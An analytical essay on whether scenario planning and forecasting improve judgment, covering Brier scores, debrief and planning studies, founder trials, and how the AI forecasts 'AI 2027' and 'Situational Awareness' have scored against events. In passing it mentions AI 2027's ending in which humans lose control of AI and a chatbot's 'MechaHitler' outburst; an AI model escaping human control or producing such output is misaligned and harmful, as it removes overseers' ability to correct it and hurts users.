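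Scenario planning can also introduce errors. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* reports a series of studies in which real but one-sided views of the business environment changed how managers, executives and postgraduates saw the future and which scenarios they developed. So a workshop that opens with a gloomy speaker may produce gloomier scenarios. Developing several scenarios doesn't fully protect against this. In the experiments reported in *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*, generating more than one explanation made people more willing to delay action and look for information, but it could also leave them feeling that they needed no more data because they already had several good explanations.

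### How to score a forecast

To find out whether any of these changes improved people's judgment, someone has to compare forecasts with results. The usual measure for forecasts with probabilities is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a single event it is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time, so a forecaster who does worse than 0.25 on average would have done better by admitting ignorance.

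The score rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is *q*, the average score for a forecast of *p* is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The forecaster can't change *q*(1 − *q*), which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The other part, (*p* − *q*)², is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. It is zero only if the forecaster states the true chance, so exaggerating or hedging never helps on average.

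The formula also shows how much a forecaster's score worsens when imagining events makes them seem more likely. Suppose each event in a series has a 20% chance of happening, and imagining them raises the forecaster's estimate to 35%. The average score worsens from 0.16 to 0.1825, a difference of 0.0225 per forecast. This difference is small, and the inflated forecast still has a 20% chance of scoring better on any single event, because it does so whenever the event happens.

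The forecaster would therefore need about 114 independent events to discover the mistake. The difference between the two scores varies from event to event with a standard deviation of 0.12, and it takes that many events for the average difference to reach twice its standard error (0.12 divided by the square root of the number of events). A team that writes one scenario and later sees whether a few of its main events happened can't learn from the results alone that it was 15 percentage points too confident. If one of its unlikely events happens and people congratulate the team, it may even draw the wrong lesson.

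### What feedback adds

A debrief can also provide feedback. It can teach more from one event than a score can, because participants can find the particular assumption or action that went wrong. At Newport, for instance, van Auken did not need many games to see that damaged battleships would have no dock.

Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined the results of many experiments in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013) and found that people and teams that held debriefs performed better afterward, on average, than those that didn't. A later meta-analysis of more studies, by Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur (2021), also found that debriefs improved performance. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for scenario planning in one important respect, because most of the studies measured performance, not only whether opinions changed.

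Findings about debriefs apply best to work that people repeat. Debriefs are common in medicine, aviation and the armed forces, where a crew can practice an emergency in the morning, discuss it and try again in the afternoon. The second exercise is usually similar to the first, so the crew can apply what it learned with little adaptation. A group that forecasts the next decade may wait years for its results and never face the same situation again.

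Feedback can also improve how people plan, not only how well they perform a task. *Systematic metacognitive reflection helps people discover farsighted decision strategies* (2023) reports an experiment in which 265 people did a five-step planning task. They repeated the task several times, and in between some of them answered questions about how they had decided what to do. This reflection helped them discover more farsighted strategies. Here too, though, they could soon use the lesson on the same kind of problem.

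Forecasting tournaments come closer to judging scenarios, because their questions are about real events and are all different. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) analyzed two years of forecasts on international politics. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The most effective training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened in the past, to average different estimates and to watch for common biases. Both this training and teamwork improved Brier scores. After the first year, the researchers grouped the best forecasters into elite teams, which did better still.

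The tournament could not isolate the effect of feedback, because everyone's forecasts were scored. It shows that training and teamwork help people who know that someone will check their answers. The elite teams' results are harder to interpret, because the researchers chose members who were already good forecasters. Still, without scores nobody could have known which training worked, since every team might have said it had learned a lot.

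### Does a story help before anyone checks it?

The experiments on imagining and scenarios show that a story changes what people believe, which options they prefer and how much attention they pay to bad outcomes. Some of these changes are useful even if nobody ever scores a forecast. For example, a person may notice a new way for a project to fail, or a manager may stop choosing differently when the same facts are worded differently.

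There is much less reason to think that a story by itself makes people's beliefs more accurate. The same exercise can make someone take a neglected risk seriously or believe in a fanciful one, and both will feel like insight. People can find out which has happened by later checking their beliefs against events. Training people to look up how often similar things have occurred may help even without such checks, but the researchers had to score people's predictions to establish that.

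Comparing the two sets of studies can't settle the matter because they differ in many ways, including the outcomes they examine. The debrief studies mostly concern task performance, the tournament concerns short-term forecasts, and the scenario studies mostly concern attitudes and choices. A good test would randomly assign people to write scenarios, receive scores on their forecasts, do both, or do neither, and then have everyone forecast a new set of events. If writing scenarios helps only when combined with feedback, it should improve the new forecasts of people who receive scores but not of people who don't.

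Such an experiment would need about 1,400 people, 350 in each of four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting that scores increase the benefit of writing by 0.3 standard deviations. An experiment of that size is feasible for a task that takes an hour, but hardly feasible for a project on which a handful of specialists work for a year.

### From short tasks to months of writing

People who write long scenarios do much more than imagine an outcome for 12.5 seconds, because they also look up facts, build models, argue with colleagues and ask outsiders for criticism. If an author's estimate rises from 20% to 35% over six months, much of the increase may come from good evidence. But the author has also gone over the same events many times, and in Szpunar and Schacter's experiment repetition alone made emotional events seem more plausible. Repetition may affect scenario authors in the same way,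 and some writers of AI scenarios worry about this themselves, but the short experiments can't show how large the effect would be.

In 1977, Henry Mintzberg made a broader objection to experiments on strategy. He argued that an organization's behavior depends on the complexity of its surroundings, which a simplified laboratory removes. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues quoted this objection in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (2023) but believed that experiments could still be valuable. They noted that there are at least 23 ways of creating scenarios and that researchers have tested few of them. Mintzberg's objection is strong against using a student experiment to predict a company's profits, but weaker against testing individuals for a bias, because managers and scenario writers are individuals too, and nothing in a complex environment obviously removes the bias.

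The benefits of scenarios can also take years to appear. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at NASA's Johnson Space Center. In 2005 the center's new director asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team wrote three scenarios that took account of private and foreign space programs. The center's leaders rejected them at a retreat in 2006, and many thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. But they began to discuss one scenario's idea that the center could become an "integrator" linking NASA with companies and other countries, and the center later formed such partnerships. The exercise would probably have looked like a failure in a questionnaire given at the end of the retreat. However, the account comes partly from a NASA insider, and the growth of private spaceflight might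 have changed the leaders' minds anyway.

The workshops that Phadnis and colleagues studied lasted a day, and participants were not held accountable for their recommendations. The researchers wrote that continual use of scenarios, as at Shell, might have a different effect, and that nobody knew how long the effect of a single use lasts. Trials with business founders have followed people for longer while they made real decisions.

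For years, reviewers have asked for better evidence that scenario planning works. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, found that most writing on scenarios explains how to make them and asserts that they work, but rarely provides robust evidence. In 2026, Chermack and colleagues referred to the method's "proven advantages" for strategy, learning and decisions, but called for better ways to assess the quality of scenarios and measure their effects on thinking. The same year, *Polyscene*, a paper by Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi on generating scenarios by computer, described the evidence that scenario planning counters biases as "mixed". "Mixed" is a fairer description than "proven", since the experiments on confidence alone have found an increase, a decrease and no change.

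Scenario writers can test whether the work improves their own judgment without waiting for a large trial. Before they start, they can write down probabilities for a list of dated events, then do so again for the same events when the scenario is finished. As the dates pass, they can calculate a Brier score for each set of probabilities. If the later set scores better, the work probably improved their judgment, although news they heard in the meantime could also explain the difference. As a rough control, a colleague who follows the same news but doesn't work on the scenario could give probabilities at both times too. The list should have a hundred or more events that don't all depend on one another, because with only ten, the better score could easily be luck.

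## Planning and results across many firms

Because few organizations record dated probabilities but nearly all keep accounts, business researchers have studied the benefits of planning by asking whether organizations that plan more also get better results. On average they do, but the difference is modest, and most studies cannot show what causes it.

### A modest correlation

Some early studies found that planning brought significant benefits, some that it made no difference, and some that it did slight harm. Boyd's *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance* (1991) combined 29 samples covering 2,496 organizations and found modest correlations between planning and nine measures of performance. Miller and Cardinal's *Strategic Planning and Firm Performance* (1994) combined 26 studies and also found a positive relationship. Miller and Cardinal concluded that most of the disagreement among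 studies came from researchers' methods rather than differences among the firms.

George, Walker and Monster (2019), in *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?*, combined 87 correlations from 31 studies of companies and public bodies. The average correlation was about 0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. To put this in plainer terms, take two organizations at random. If planning and performance both follow a bell curve, the chance that the one that plans more also performs better is

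½ + arcsin(*r*)/π,

where *r* is the correlation. For 0.23 this is about 57%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Differences in planning account statistically for only about 5% of the variation in performance (0.23²).

The correlations also varied much more than chance would explain. If the underlying correlations follow a bell curve, the spread that George and colleagues reported implies that 95% of them lie between about −0.12 and 0.52, and that roughly one in ten is negative. The correlation did not clearly differ between public and private organizations, or between American organizations and others. It was strongest when researchers measured performance as effectiveness, meaning whether an organization achieved its goals, and weakest when they measured efficiency. The correlation with effectiveness may be partly circular, because an organization with a formal plan has written goals it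 can report achieving.

Most of the studies measured both planning and results with the same survey. A manager who is proud of the company's planning may also describe its results generously, and correlations were about 0.16 lower in studies that used separate sources. For formal planning in American companies, the equation that George and colleagues fitted implies a correlation with financial performance of only about 0.11 when the data come from separate sources. The true average may be lower still, because one of their two tests for publication bias suggested that studies with weak results were missing.

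Imprecise questionnaires, by contrast, usually make a correlation look weaker than it is. Hamann, Halw and Guenther corrected for this in *Meta-analysis of the corporate planning–organizational performance relationship* (2023), which covered 183 samples. They found a relationship between planning and performance, and it was stable over time, according to TU Dresden's *Does corporate planning pay off?* (2023).

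Average results are a less reliable guide for small companies. In *Should entrepreneurs plan or just storm the castle?*, Brinckmann, Grichnik and Kapsa (2010) found that business planning helped small firms, but that the benefit depended significantly on how new the firm was and on the surrounding culture. They recommended combining planning with learning.

### What the correlation could mean

George and colleagues wrote that their findings contradict many critiques of strategic planning, including Mintzberg's. The findings count against the idea that formal planning usually does harm, but they are much weaker evidence that planning causes better results, because good managers may both plan more and run their companies better in other ways. If management quality has a correlation of 0.5 with both planning and performance, then planning and performance will have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5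 = 0.25 even if planning does nothing. This is slightly more than George and colleagues found. Success may also lead to planning, since a profitable company can afford a planning department.

Managers who plan seem to differ from those who don't. *Of those who plan* (Brinckmann, Dew and colleagues, 2018) examines how education and work experience affect a manager's inclination to plan. Educated and experienced managers may prefer planning "without critically analysing why", according to an Esade article based on this research, *The thinking patterns of planners versus non-planners*.

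If planning improves results, it may do so simply by coordinating people. When a factory and a sales department work from the same plan, the sales department can avoid promising customers goods that nobody is making, even if neither has learned much or foreseen anything unusual. Consistent with this, *The Role of Information or The Information from Roles?* (2021), an analysis of 60 studies, links planning to managers' job performance through role clarity, or how well managers understand what their job requires. Hamann and colleagues also found that manufacturing firms benefited more than others, as one would expect if planning helps most where each step of the work depends on the one before.

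George and colleagues found that participation in planning correlated less strongly with performance than formal procedure did. This fits poorly with the learning view. De Geus thought that people act slowly and badly on conclusions they have not reached themselves, so planning should help more when more people take part. However, only seven of the studies measured participation, and the participants could include outside interest groups as well as the managers who would have to act.

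These results don't test the prediction view either. George and colleagues classified planning by how formal, comprehensive and participatory it was, so a company could score highly on all three even if its forecasts were consistently wrong.

### Foresight in 2008 and profits in 2015

A study that measures planning first and performance years later can at least rule out that the later success caused the planning. Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, surveyed large European companies in 2008 about their corporate foresight, meaning their practices for noticing change, working out its consequences and trying out responses. They then looked up the companies' results for 2015. They invited 467 companies and got usable answers from 83. They found profit figures for 70 of these, 42 of which were publicly traded.

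Rohrbeck and Kum rated each company's foresight from 1 to 4, based on whichever of those three activities it did worst. They also rated how much foresight the company needed, based on how complex and changeable its surroundings were. They called a company "vigilant" if the two ratings matched, which was true of 36% of the companies.

Vigilant companies made up 63% of those that outperformed their industries on profit in 2015, but only 24% of the underperformers. The vigilant companies' average profitability was 16%, compared with an industry average of 12%. Their market value had grown by 75% since 2008, compared with 25% for the whole sample.

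These differences are large, but the evidence for them is weak. Rohrbeck and Kum treated any difference above 15% as significant instead of using standard significance tests. In two groups of 15 companies, a gap of more than 15 percentage points would arise by chance about a third of the time. The 39-point gap between outperformers and underperformers is harder to attribute to chance, but they did not control for research spending, ownership or past performance, and recommended that later studies do so.

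Past performance matters especially here because in 2008 the most profitable companies were less well prepared than the least profitable ones. Rohrbeck and Kum took this as a sign that good management was not simply producing both foresight and profit. But companies often recover after a bad year anyway, which may help explain why 40% of the vigilant companies moved into a higher performance group by 2015, compared with 9% of the others. Recovery alone would probably have brought the vigilant companies only back to average, but they ended up above it.

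The study also does not show that more foresight is better. Companies with more foresight than they needed did worst on market value, which fell by 6%, and a company in a calm industry could count as vigilant while doing very little foresight work. The study cannot separate learning from prediction either, because none of the survey's 35 questions about foresight asked whether a company's forecasts had come true. They covered matters such as which sources the company scanned and whether its staff challenged basic assumptions.

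### Teaching founders to predict

Randomized trials address the problem of well-run firms, because random assignment should divide the good managers about equally between the groups. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision making* (Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial with 116 Italian start-ups. All the founders received ten training sessions, but instructors taught only half of them to predict how their idea would perform and to test those predictions rigorously.

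*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) added three more trials, in Milan, Turin and London, for a total of 759 firms. Founders in both the treatment and control groups learned to lay out a business model on one page, interview customers, and run surveys and experiments, and they received feedback. The control founders could use these tools as they liked, while the treated founders had to explain why their business should work, derive hypotheses from that theory, test them and revise their beliefs.

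A London founder who sold consumer electronics believed that customers did not understand technology and only wanted to solve a particular problem. If so, advertising a product as a solution should sell more of it than advertising its technical features. He tested this by advertising some memory cards as solutions for specific devices, and they sold much better than the cards he advertised as products. Memory cards became a third of his business. If they had sold no better, he would still have learned something about his customers, and he would have paid only for a few advertisements.

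In the first trial, 49% of the treated founders switched to a different idea at least once, compared with 21% of the control group, according to the Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials. Within nine months, 40% of the treated founders and 35% of the control group had stopped work on their idea. The trial was small enough that this difference could easily be due to chance.

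In the larger set of trials, the training made founders 9.8 percentage points more likely to stop, and treated founders also stopped earlier. The training had no clear effect on the average number of major changes to the business, but it made founders 8.3 points more likely to make exactly one and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two. Treated founders therefore seem to have become more selective about changing their businesses, not just more willing to do so, as the first trial suggested.

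Treated firms also earned about €7,000 more on average over the period, which was nine months in London and up to 16 in the other trials. This is large compared with the overall average of about €15,800, but the estimate is fragile because many firms earned nothing and one earned €1.49 million. If that firm was in the treated group, it would account for more than half of the difference. The difference was positive in all four trials but statistically significant on its own only in Turin. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, the training in the first two trials raised average revenue but did not make founders more likely to earn any revenue.

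### Why better predictions lead founders to stop

Camuffo and colleagues explained these results with a simple model. A founder commits to an idea if its estimated chance of success is above some threshold. Otherwise, she switches to another idea whose expected chance is above the threshold, or stops if there isn't one. Suppose a founder gives her current idea a 30% chance and the best alternative a 45% chance. She continues if her threshold is 25%, switches if it is 40%, and stops if it is 50%.

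In this model, the training helps founders find their better ideas sooner, which raises the estimated chances of the first few. It also makes them more aware of how an idea could fail, so they set a higher threshold. The second effect must outweigh the first to explain why more founders stopped. Camuffo and colleagues developed this explanation after seeing the results, and they called for more direct tests of it.

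They counted stopping as a benefit because it frees a founder's time and money for something better. Nobody knows what the abandoned businesses would have earned, and some might have succeeded. The revenue result is somewhat reassuring because it includes the founders who stopped. The group that received the training earned more than the group that did not, even though more of its members had stopped.

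The control group is the most useful feature of these trials for the debate about planning. Its members attended the same number of sessions on the same topics, and talked through their businesses with instructors and other founders. Both groups were, in Eisenhower's phrase, "steeped in the character of the problem." The treated founders did better because of something more specific, and their training differed mainly in making them state what they expected and why, and then check it. Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues thought the training worked by making founders' judgments more precise, so that they were less likely to pursue a bad idea or drop a good one. The Innovation Growth Lab calls the evidence for this suggestive.

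These founders seem to have learned by predicting, so the two views of planning are hard to separate. A founder who drops a bad idea because a prediction failed in the second week has gained a lot from a wrong forecast. The value of the plan in that case depends on how soon and how cheaply the founder finds out that the prediction was wrong.

The trials cannot show which part of the training mattered, because it taught theorizing, predicting and testing together. The training raised founders' average score by only about 0.3 on a 0-to-5 scale of how scientifically they made decisions. Either a small change in method has large effects, or the training also helped in ways the scale did not measure. Founders could also get feedback quickly, like the crews in the debrief studies.

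### Keeping a record

*Planning not to learn*, a 2004 newspaper column by Vijay Govindarajan and Chris Trimble, who taught at Dartmouth's business school, considered decisions with slower feedback. It described Kip, a manager who ran a new business inside a larger company and avoided planning because he thought it meant predicting outcomes, which nobody could do in a young industry. Govindarajan and Trimble replied that he should predict in order to learn. The leader of a new business starts with wild guesses, and comparing them with results gradually turns them into informed estimates and then reliable forecasts.

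Govindarajan and Trimble thought this happens naturally only when feedback is immediate, as when a child swings a bat and sees whether it hits the ball. In business, results come much later, so a company needs a procedure in which predictions are "made, recorded, retained, and eventually compared with outcomes". They wanted Kip to identify a handful of unknowns that could ruin the business and decide how to resolve each one quickly, rather than produce the detailed plans of an established business.

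Kip invested in several business models at once during the dot-com boom. When the money ran out, he could not tell which were working, and the company failed. Many businesses with careful plans failed in the same crash, so his story does not prove that records would have saved him. The founder trials are better evidence that making and testing predictions helps, but they did not test whether writing predictions down helps. The main reason to keep a written record is that after three years the manager may have forgotten the original estimate or moved to another job.

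## How detailed AI scenarios have scored against events

Some people who wrote detailed AI scenarios have kept the kind of record that Govindarajan and Trimble recommended to managers. They published dated predictions, and they or their readers later compared those predictions with events.

An early example is "What 2026 Looks Like", which Daniel Kokotajlo posted in August 2021. It describes AI year by year from 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo wrote the most plausible first year he could, then asked what would follow from it, and repeated this for each later year. In the Asterisk interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he said he had not been confident in every detail, but that the method had worked better than he expected.

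In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside reader graded Kokotajlo's predictions for 2022 to 2024. In total, 19 of 35 were entirely correct, 9 were ambiguous or partly correct, and 7 were wrong. The share that were entirely correct fell each year, from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. The grader found the overall record impressive, and it probably is, but nobody graded a similar list written in 2021 by another well-informed person, so it is hard to tell how much of the success came from Kokotajlo's skill.

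### AI 2027 as a forecast

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo the year after he wrote the story. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write a sequel, which became AI 2027. His co-authors were Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, the blogger Scott Alexander and Eli Lifland, a forecaster with an excellent record in tournaments. Alexander rewrote the others' material to make it more readable.

AI 2027 covers 2025 and 2026 in periods of several months, then 2027 month by month. The team wrote one period at a time until it reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started over. It first wrote a "race" ending, in which the leading company presses ahead and humans lose control of AI, and then added a more hopeful "slowdown" ending that starts from roughly the same situation.

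Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) intended *AI 2027* as a forecast. They wrote that it was not a recommendation and that "Our goal is predictive accuracy," though they also called the task impossible. They wrote it partly so that people could later work out who had been right, and they offered prizes for the best competing scenarios. The group's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, sets out a policy they favor, so predictive accuracy would be a less suitable test of it.

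### How the authors grade it

Even a good twenty-step scenario may have only a 12% chance of coming true in full, so a fair grader needs a test other than whether every step happened. Kokotajlo and Lifland described theirs in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They write a concrete story, wait, and then check whether events are roughly following it or taking a completely different course. If events are following it, they estimate how fast reality is moving compared with the story and shift their forecasts earlier or later to match.

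The result is a pace ratio. If a measure was supposed to change by *P* and actually changed by *A* over the same time, the ratio is

*r* = *A* / *P*,

and a part of the story that lasts *T* months should take *T*/*r* months in reality. Suppose a test score was supposed to rise by 20 points and rose by 13. The ratio is 13/20 = 0.65, so 20 months of story would take 20/0.65, or about 31 months.

For some measures, the pace ratio depends heavily on the scale. Suppose a scenario predicts that the computing power of the largest data center will grow a hundredfold in 20 months, but it grows only tenfold. By subtraction, the center has gained 9 times its starting capacity instead of the predicted 99 times, so the ratio is 0.09. Counted in tenfold increases, it has made one of the predicted two, so the ratio is 0.5. At those paces, the predicted growth would take about 18 years or 40 months, respectively.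 Counting tenfold increases is more sensible for anything that grows exponentially, because by subtraction almost all of the growth comes at the end.

The method also assumes that one ratio will hold for the rest of the scenario. This is a strong assumption for AI 2027, because its central claim is that progress will speed up sharply once AI does the research.

### The grade for 2025

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The scenario goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen about 32 to 51 months after publication, from December 2027 to July 2029, which matches the AI Futures Project's range of late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030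 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly than before.

Results varied widely around the average. The worst result on a published test was for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, for a ratio of about 0.2. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, but the scenario's leading company was worth that much in June. Computing power was mostly on pace, though the authors thought that no company had done a training run substantially larger than one OpenAI had finished by February 2025.

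A forecaster should save the exact prediction, because the score can depend on which version is tested. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of coding tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a person would take. At an 80% success rate, progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the scenario's forecasting model in which coding is automated as early as in the scenario. But it was only 0.66 times as fast as in a published graph, which had a steeper curve and contained an error. The first figure is the better test of the reasoning behind the forecast, while the second better tests what the public was told, since readers in April 2025 had only the graph.

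Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 numerical predictions, 7 of them about computing power. Averaging all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They instead averaged within each category first, which gave 58–66%, because they did not want computing power to dominate the grade. Their reason is sound, since the main uncertainty is how capable AI will become with a given amount of computing power. Choosing the less flattering number also helps their credibility.

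Lifland and Kokotajlo judged the scenario's qualitative descriptions separately and found most of them on pace. In mid-2025, for instance, companies were advertising AI agents as personal assistants, as the scenario had described, but few people used them, while coding agents were beginning to change how programmers worked. The scenario clearly overstated the leading company's advantage. It put other companies 3 to 9 months behind, whereas Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the real lead among top American companies at 0 to 2 months.

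These verdicts are less informative than the numbers, because phrases like "broadly accurate" can be applied generously. Some of the predictions were also very safe. The scenario described how companies train a model to follow a written specification of its behavior, which the authors conceded was "an easy one" because it was already true when they published. They were less sure how to grade the prediction that AI products would have no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but users had partly prompted it to do so, and a footnote in the scenario excluded incidents that users cause.

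### The grade in August 2026

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimated pace to 70–90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. Kokotajlo's own summary figure was 75%. At that pace, by mid-2027 companies would have an "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

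The grade rose partly because progress had sped up and partly because old predictions had been dropped, including the poor ones for test scores in mid-2025. If five measures have ratios of 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the average is 0.70. Without the first, it is about 0.83, even though nothing in the world has changed. Dropping expired predictions is reasonable for estimating the current pace, but it makes the February and August grades poor evidence of a trend. To judge how good the scenario was, a scorer should keep every prediction.

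The August grading rated the scenario's section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, very accurate, but the section on mid-2026 mostly wrong. In the mid-2026 section, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority, and the leading American company becomes secure against major criminal hacking groups. As of August, neither seemed to have happened. The scenario was about right that the best Chinese models would be six months behind, since one analysis put the gap at about four months.

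The team's largest error was about public attention. The survey they had chosen to measure how important Americans considered AI showed no increase, although they had the impression that people were talking about it far more. In the comments on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader replied that he trusted the survey more, because people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it. One author agreed that outsiders should trust the survey over the team's impressions, but he thought they perhaps should have left public attention out, because it does not speed up AI progress. Leaving it out makes sense if the goal is to predict when an automated coder will arrive. But public attention is part of the future the scenario described, and a politician who relied on the scenario would want to know that this part was wrong.

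### What other graders found

An independent tracker run from Hamburg follows 53 predictions from AI 2027. About a year after publication, it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. So 27 of the 53, or 51%, were confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. That share rises to 61% if the untestable predictions are excluded, and to 87% if the "emerging" ones are excluded too, so someone who wanted to praise or criticize the scenario could choose the figure that suited them.

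In the tracker, predictions about AI's abilities tended to come true late, while some about security risks came true early. For example, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws by itself, about a year before a fictional model does something similar in the story. A single pace ratio can't represent this change in order, because it assumes that only the speed of events changes. A government that delayed its security measures because AI was moving at 65% of the predicted pace would have been caught unprepared.

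In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published another well-known forecast, "Situational Awareness". The 165-page essay argued that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. A year later, Delisle (2025) graded it in a similar way, checking its estimates of computing power and other inputs against public data. He found that the estimates mostly held up, but called the work inherently noisy.

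A scorecard from the second anniversary of Aschenbrenner's essay graded eight of its major predictions. Three were on track, one was wrong, two were open and two were too early to grade. He did best on investment in computing, which grew even faster than he predicted. He also predicted that freely available models would fade as American companies kept their methods secret. The scorecard marked this wrong because freely available Chinese models were only about 3 to 6 months behind. Some readers disagreed, since the very best models were still proprietary. The scorecard used the broader reading of the prediction because the essay's policy advice depended on it. If others can copy a model within months, keeping it secret gains a country a little time but not a lasting advantage.

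The same grader stated in advance what would change each verdict. For example, the verdict on freely available models would return to "open" if the gap grew past about 18 months for two generations. This makes it harder to keep reinterpreting a prediction until it fits.

Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast got a poor mark in an earlier scorecard, from March 2026. He had predicted that AI revenue would reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the highest estimate at the time was about $60 billion. One reader thought the forecast was not bad, since it was off by less than a factor of two with several months left. That was a reasonable objection, because AI revenue can grow several times over in a year.

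*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, analyzed a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their careers and many of them expecting AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. The AI Futures Project co-wrote it, so it is only partly an outside check. The forecasters' median predictions for technical tests were mostly close. On a set of very hard math problems, they expected 40% and the best model got 40.7%. They overestimated the result on SWE-bench Verified, as AI 2027 did, expecting 88% when the result was about 81%. They were much too low on cybersecurity tasks, expecting 62% when the result was 82%.

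The forecasters did worse on the effects of AI outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. AI 2027 was fairly accurate on revenue but made a similar mistake about public attention.

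### What a good grade can show

In the survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance. This matters for every AI scenario because the 2025 scores did not show which group was right about the long run.

The same may be true of AI 2027, which describes fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and an explosion after that. Suppose someone gives the explosive story a 30% chance. If it is true, they think there is an 80% chance that the predictions for 2025 and 2026 would be roughly on track. If it is false, they still think the chance is 60%, because skeptics also expect test scores and spending to rise. After seeing the predictions succeed, they should raise their estimate to

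(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.36, or about 36%.

This is a small change for two years of accurate predictions. Kokotajlo has said that AI 2027 attempts something harder than "What 2026 Looks Like", which mainly had to extend existing trends. Lifland disagreed that the two views would look almost the same until very advanced AI arrives. He expected useful evidence before then, though he thought people would have to look for it carefully. If he is right, the best early test is how much AI speeds up AI research, because that speedup drives the explosion in the story.

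This was also the measure with the lowest grade in February, at about 17% of the predicted pace. But much of the shortfall came from a revised baseline, because AI 2027 had overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers. In an invented example, forecasters believe that AI currently makes research 1.30 times as fast and predict 1.50 in a year. A year later, they estimate 1.32 and decide that the starting figure must have been only 1.12. Progress is then 10% of the predicted pace if measured from the original starting point (0.02 out of 0.20), but 100% if measured from the corrected one (0.20 out of 0.20).

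The forecasters were right about how fast AI's contribution to research would grow but wrong about its starting level. Someone planning for next year needs to know the current level, while the growth rate is more useful for judging whether research is accelerating. The forecasters kept the low grade, which is fair because the original figure was part of their published forecast, but the grade doesn't show that AI's contribution grew at a sixth of the expected speed.

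The authors graded their own claims, but this is less of a problem because they published their figures and other people reached broadly similar conclusions. The authors still chose which claims to grade, and readers can check a revenue figure much more easily than an estimate of how much AI helps researchers inside a company.

### The year in the title

When AI 2027 came out, its forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI that matches top experts to arrive, but not the year by which it had a 50% chance of arriving. The two years can differ a lot when a forecast has a long tail. Suppose a forecaster gives AI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative chance is only 26% by the end of 2027 and doesn't pass 50% until 2029.

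Scott Alexander wrote in his launch announcement, *Introducing AI 2027*, that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing and that the others' medians were later. He suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", and admitted that the team kept the year partly because changing it would have been annoying. When a critic argued in *My AI predictions for 2027* that the scenario was too fast, one of the scenario's authors replied that they all expected things to take longer. Lifland described the scenario slightly differently in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, saying that the broad story was what they thought most likely, although any particular detail was unlikely.

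If the story was faster than its authors expected, they should have predicted a pace ratio below 1, which affects what counts as a good grade. Kokotajlo's median of 2028, if it meant the middle of the year, was about 39 months after publication, while the middle of 2027 was 27 months after, so his forecast implied a ratio of roughly 27/39, or 0.7. Lifland's median for AI that outperforms the best human programmers was 2030, about 63 months after publication, and in the story it arrives after 23, so his forecast implied a ratio of about 0.37. The comparison is rough, because a late median can also reflect the risk of an obstacle that stops progress. But by this measure, the February grade of 65% was close to the pace Kokotajlo had expected and considerably faster than the pace Lifland had expected.

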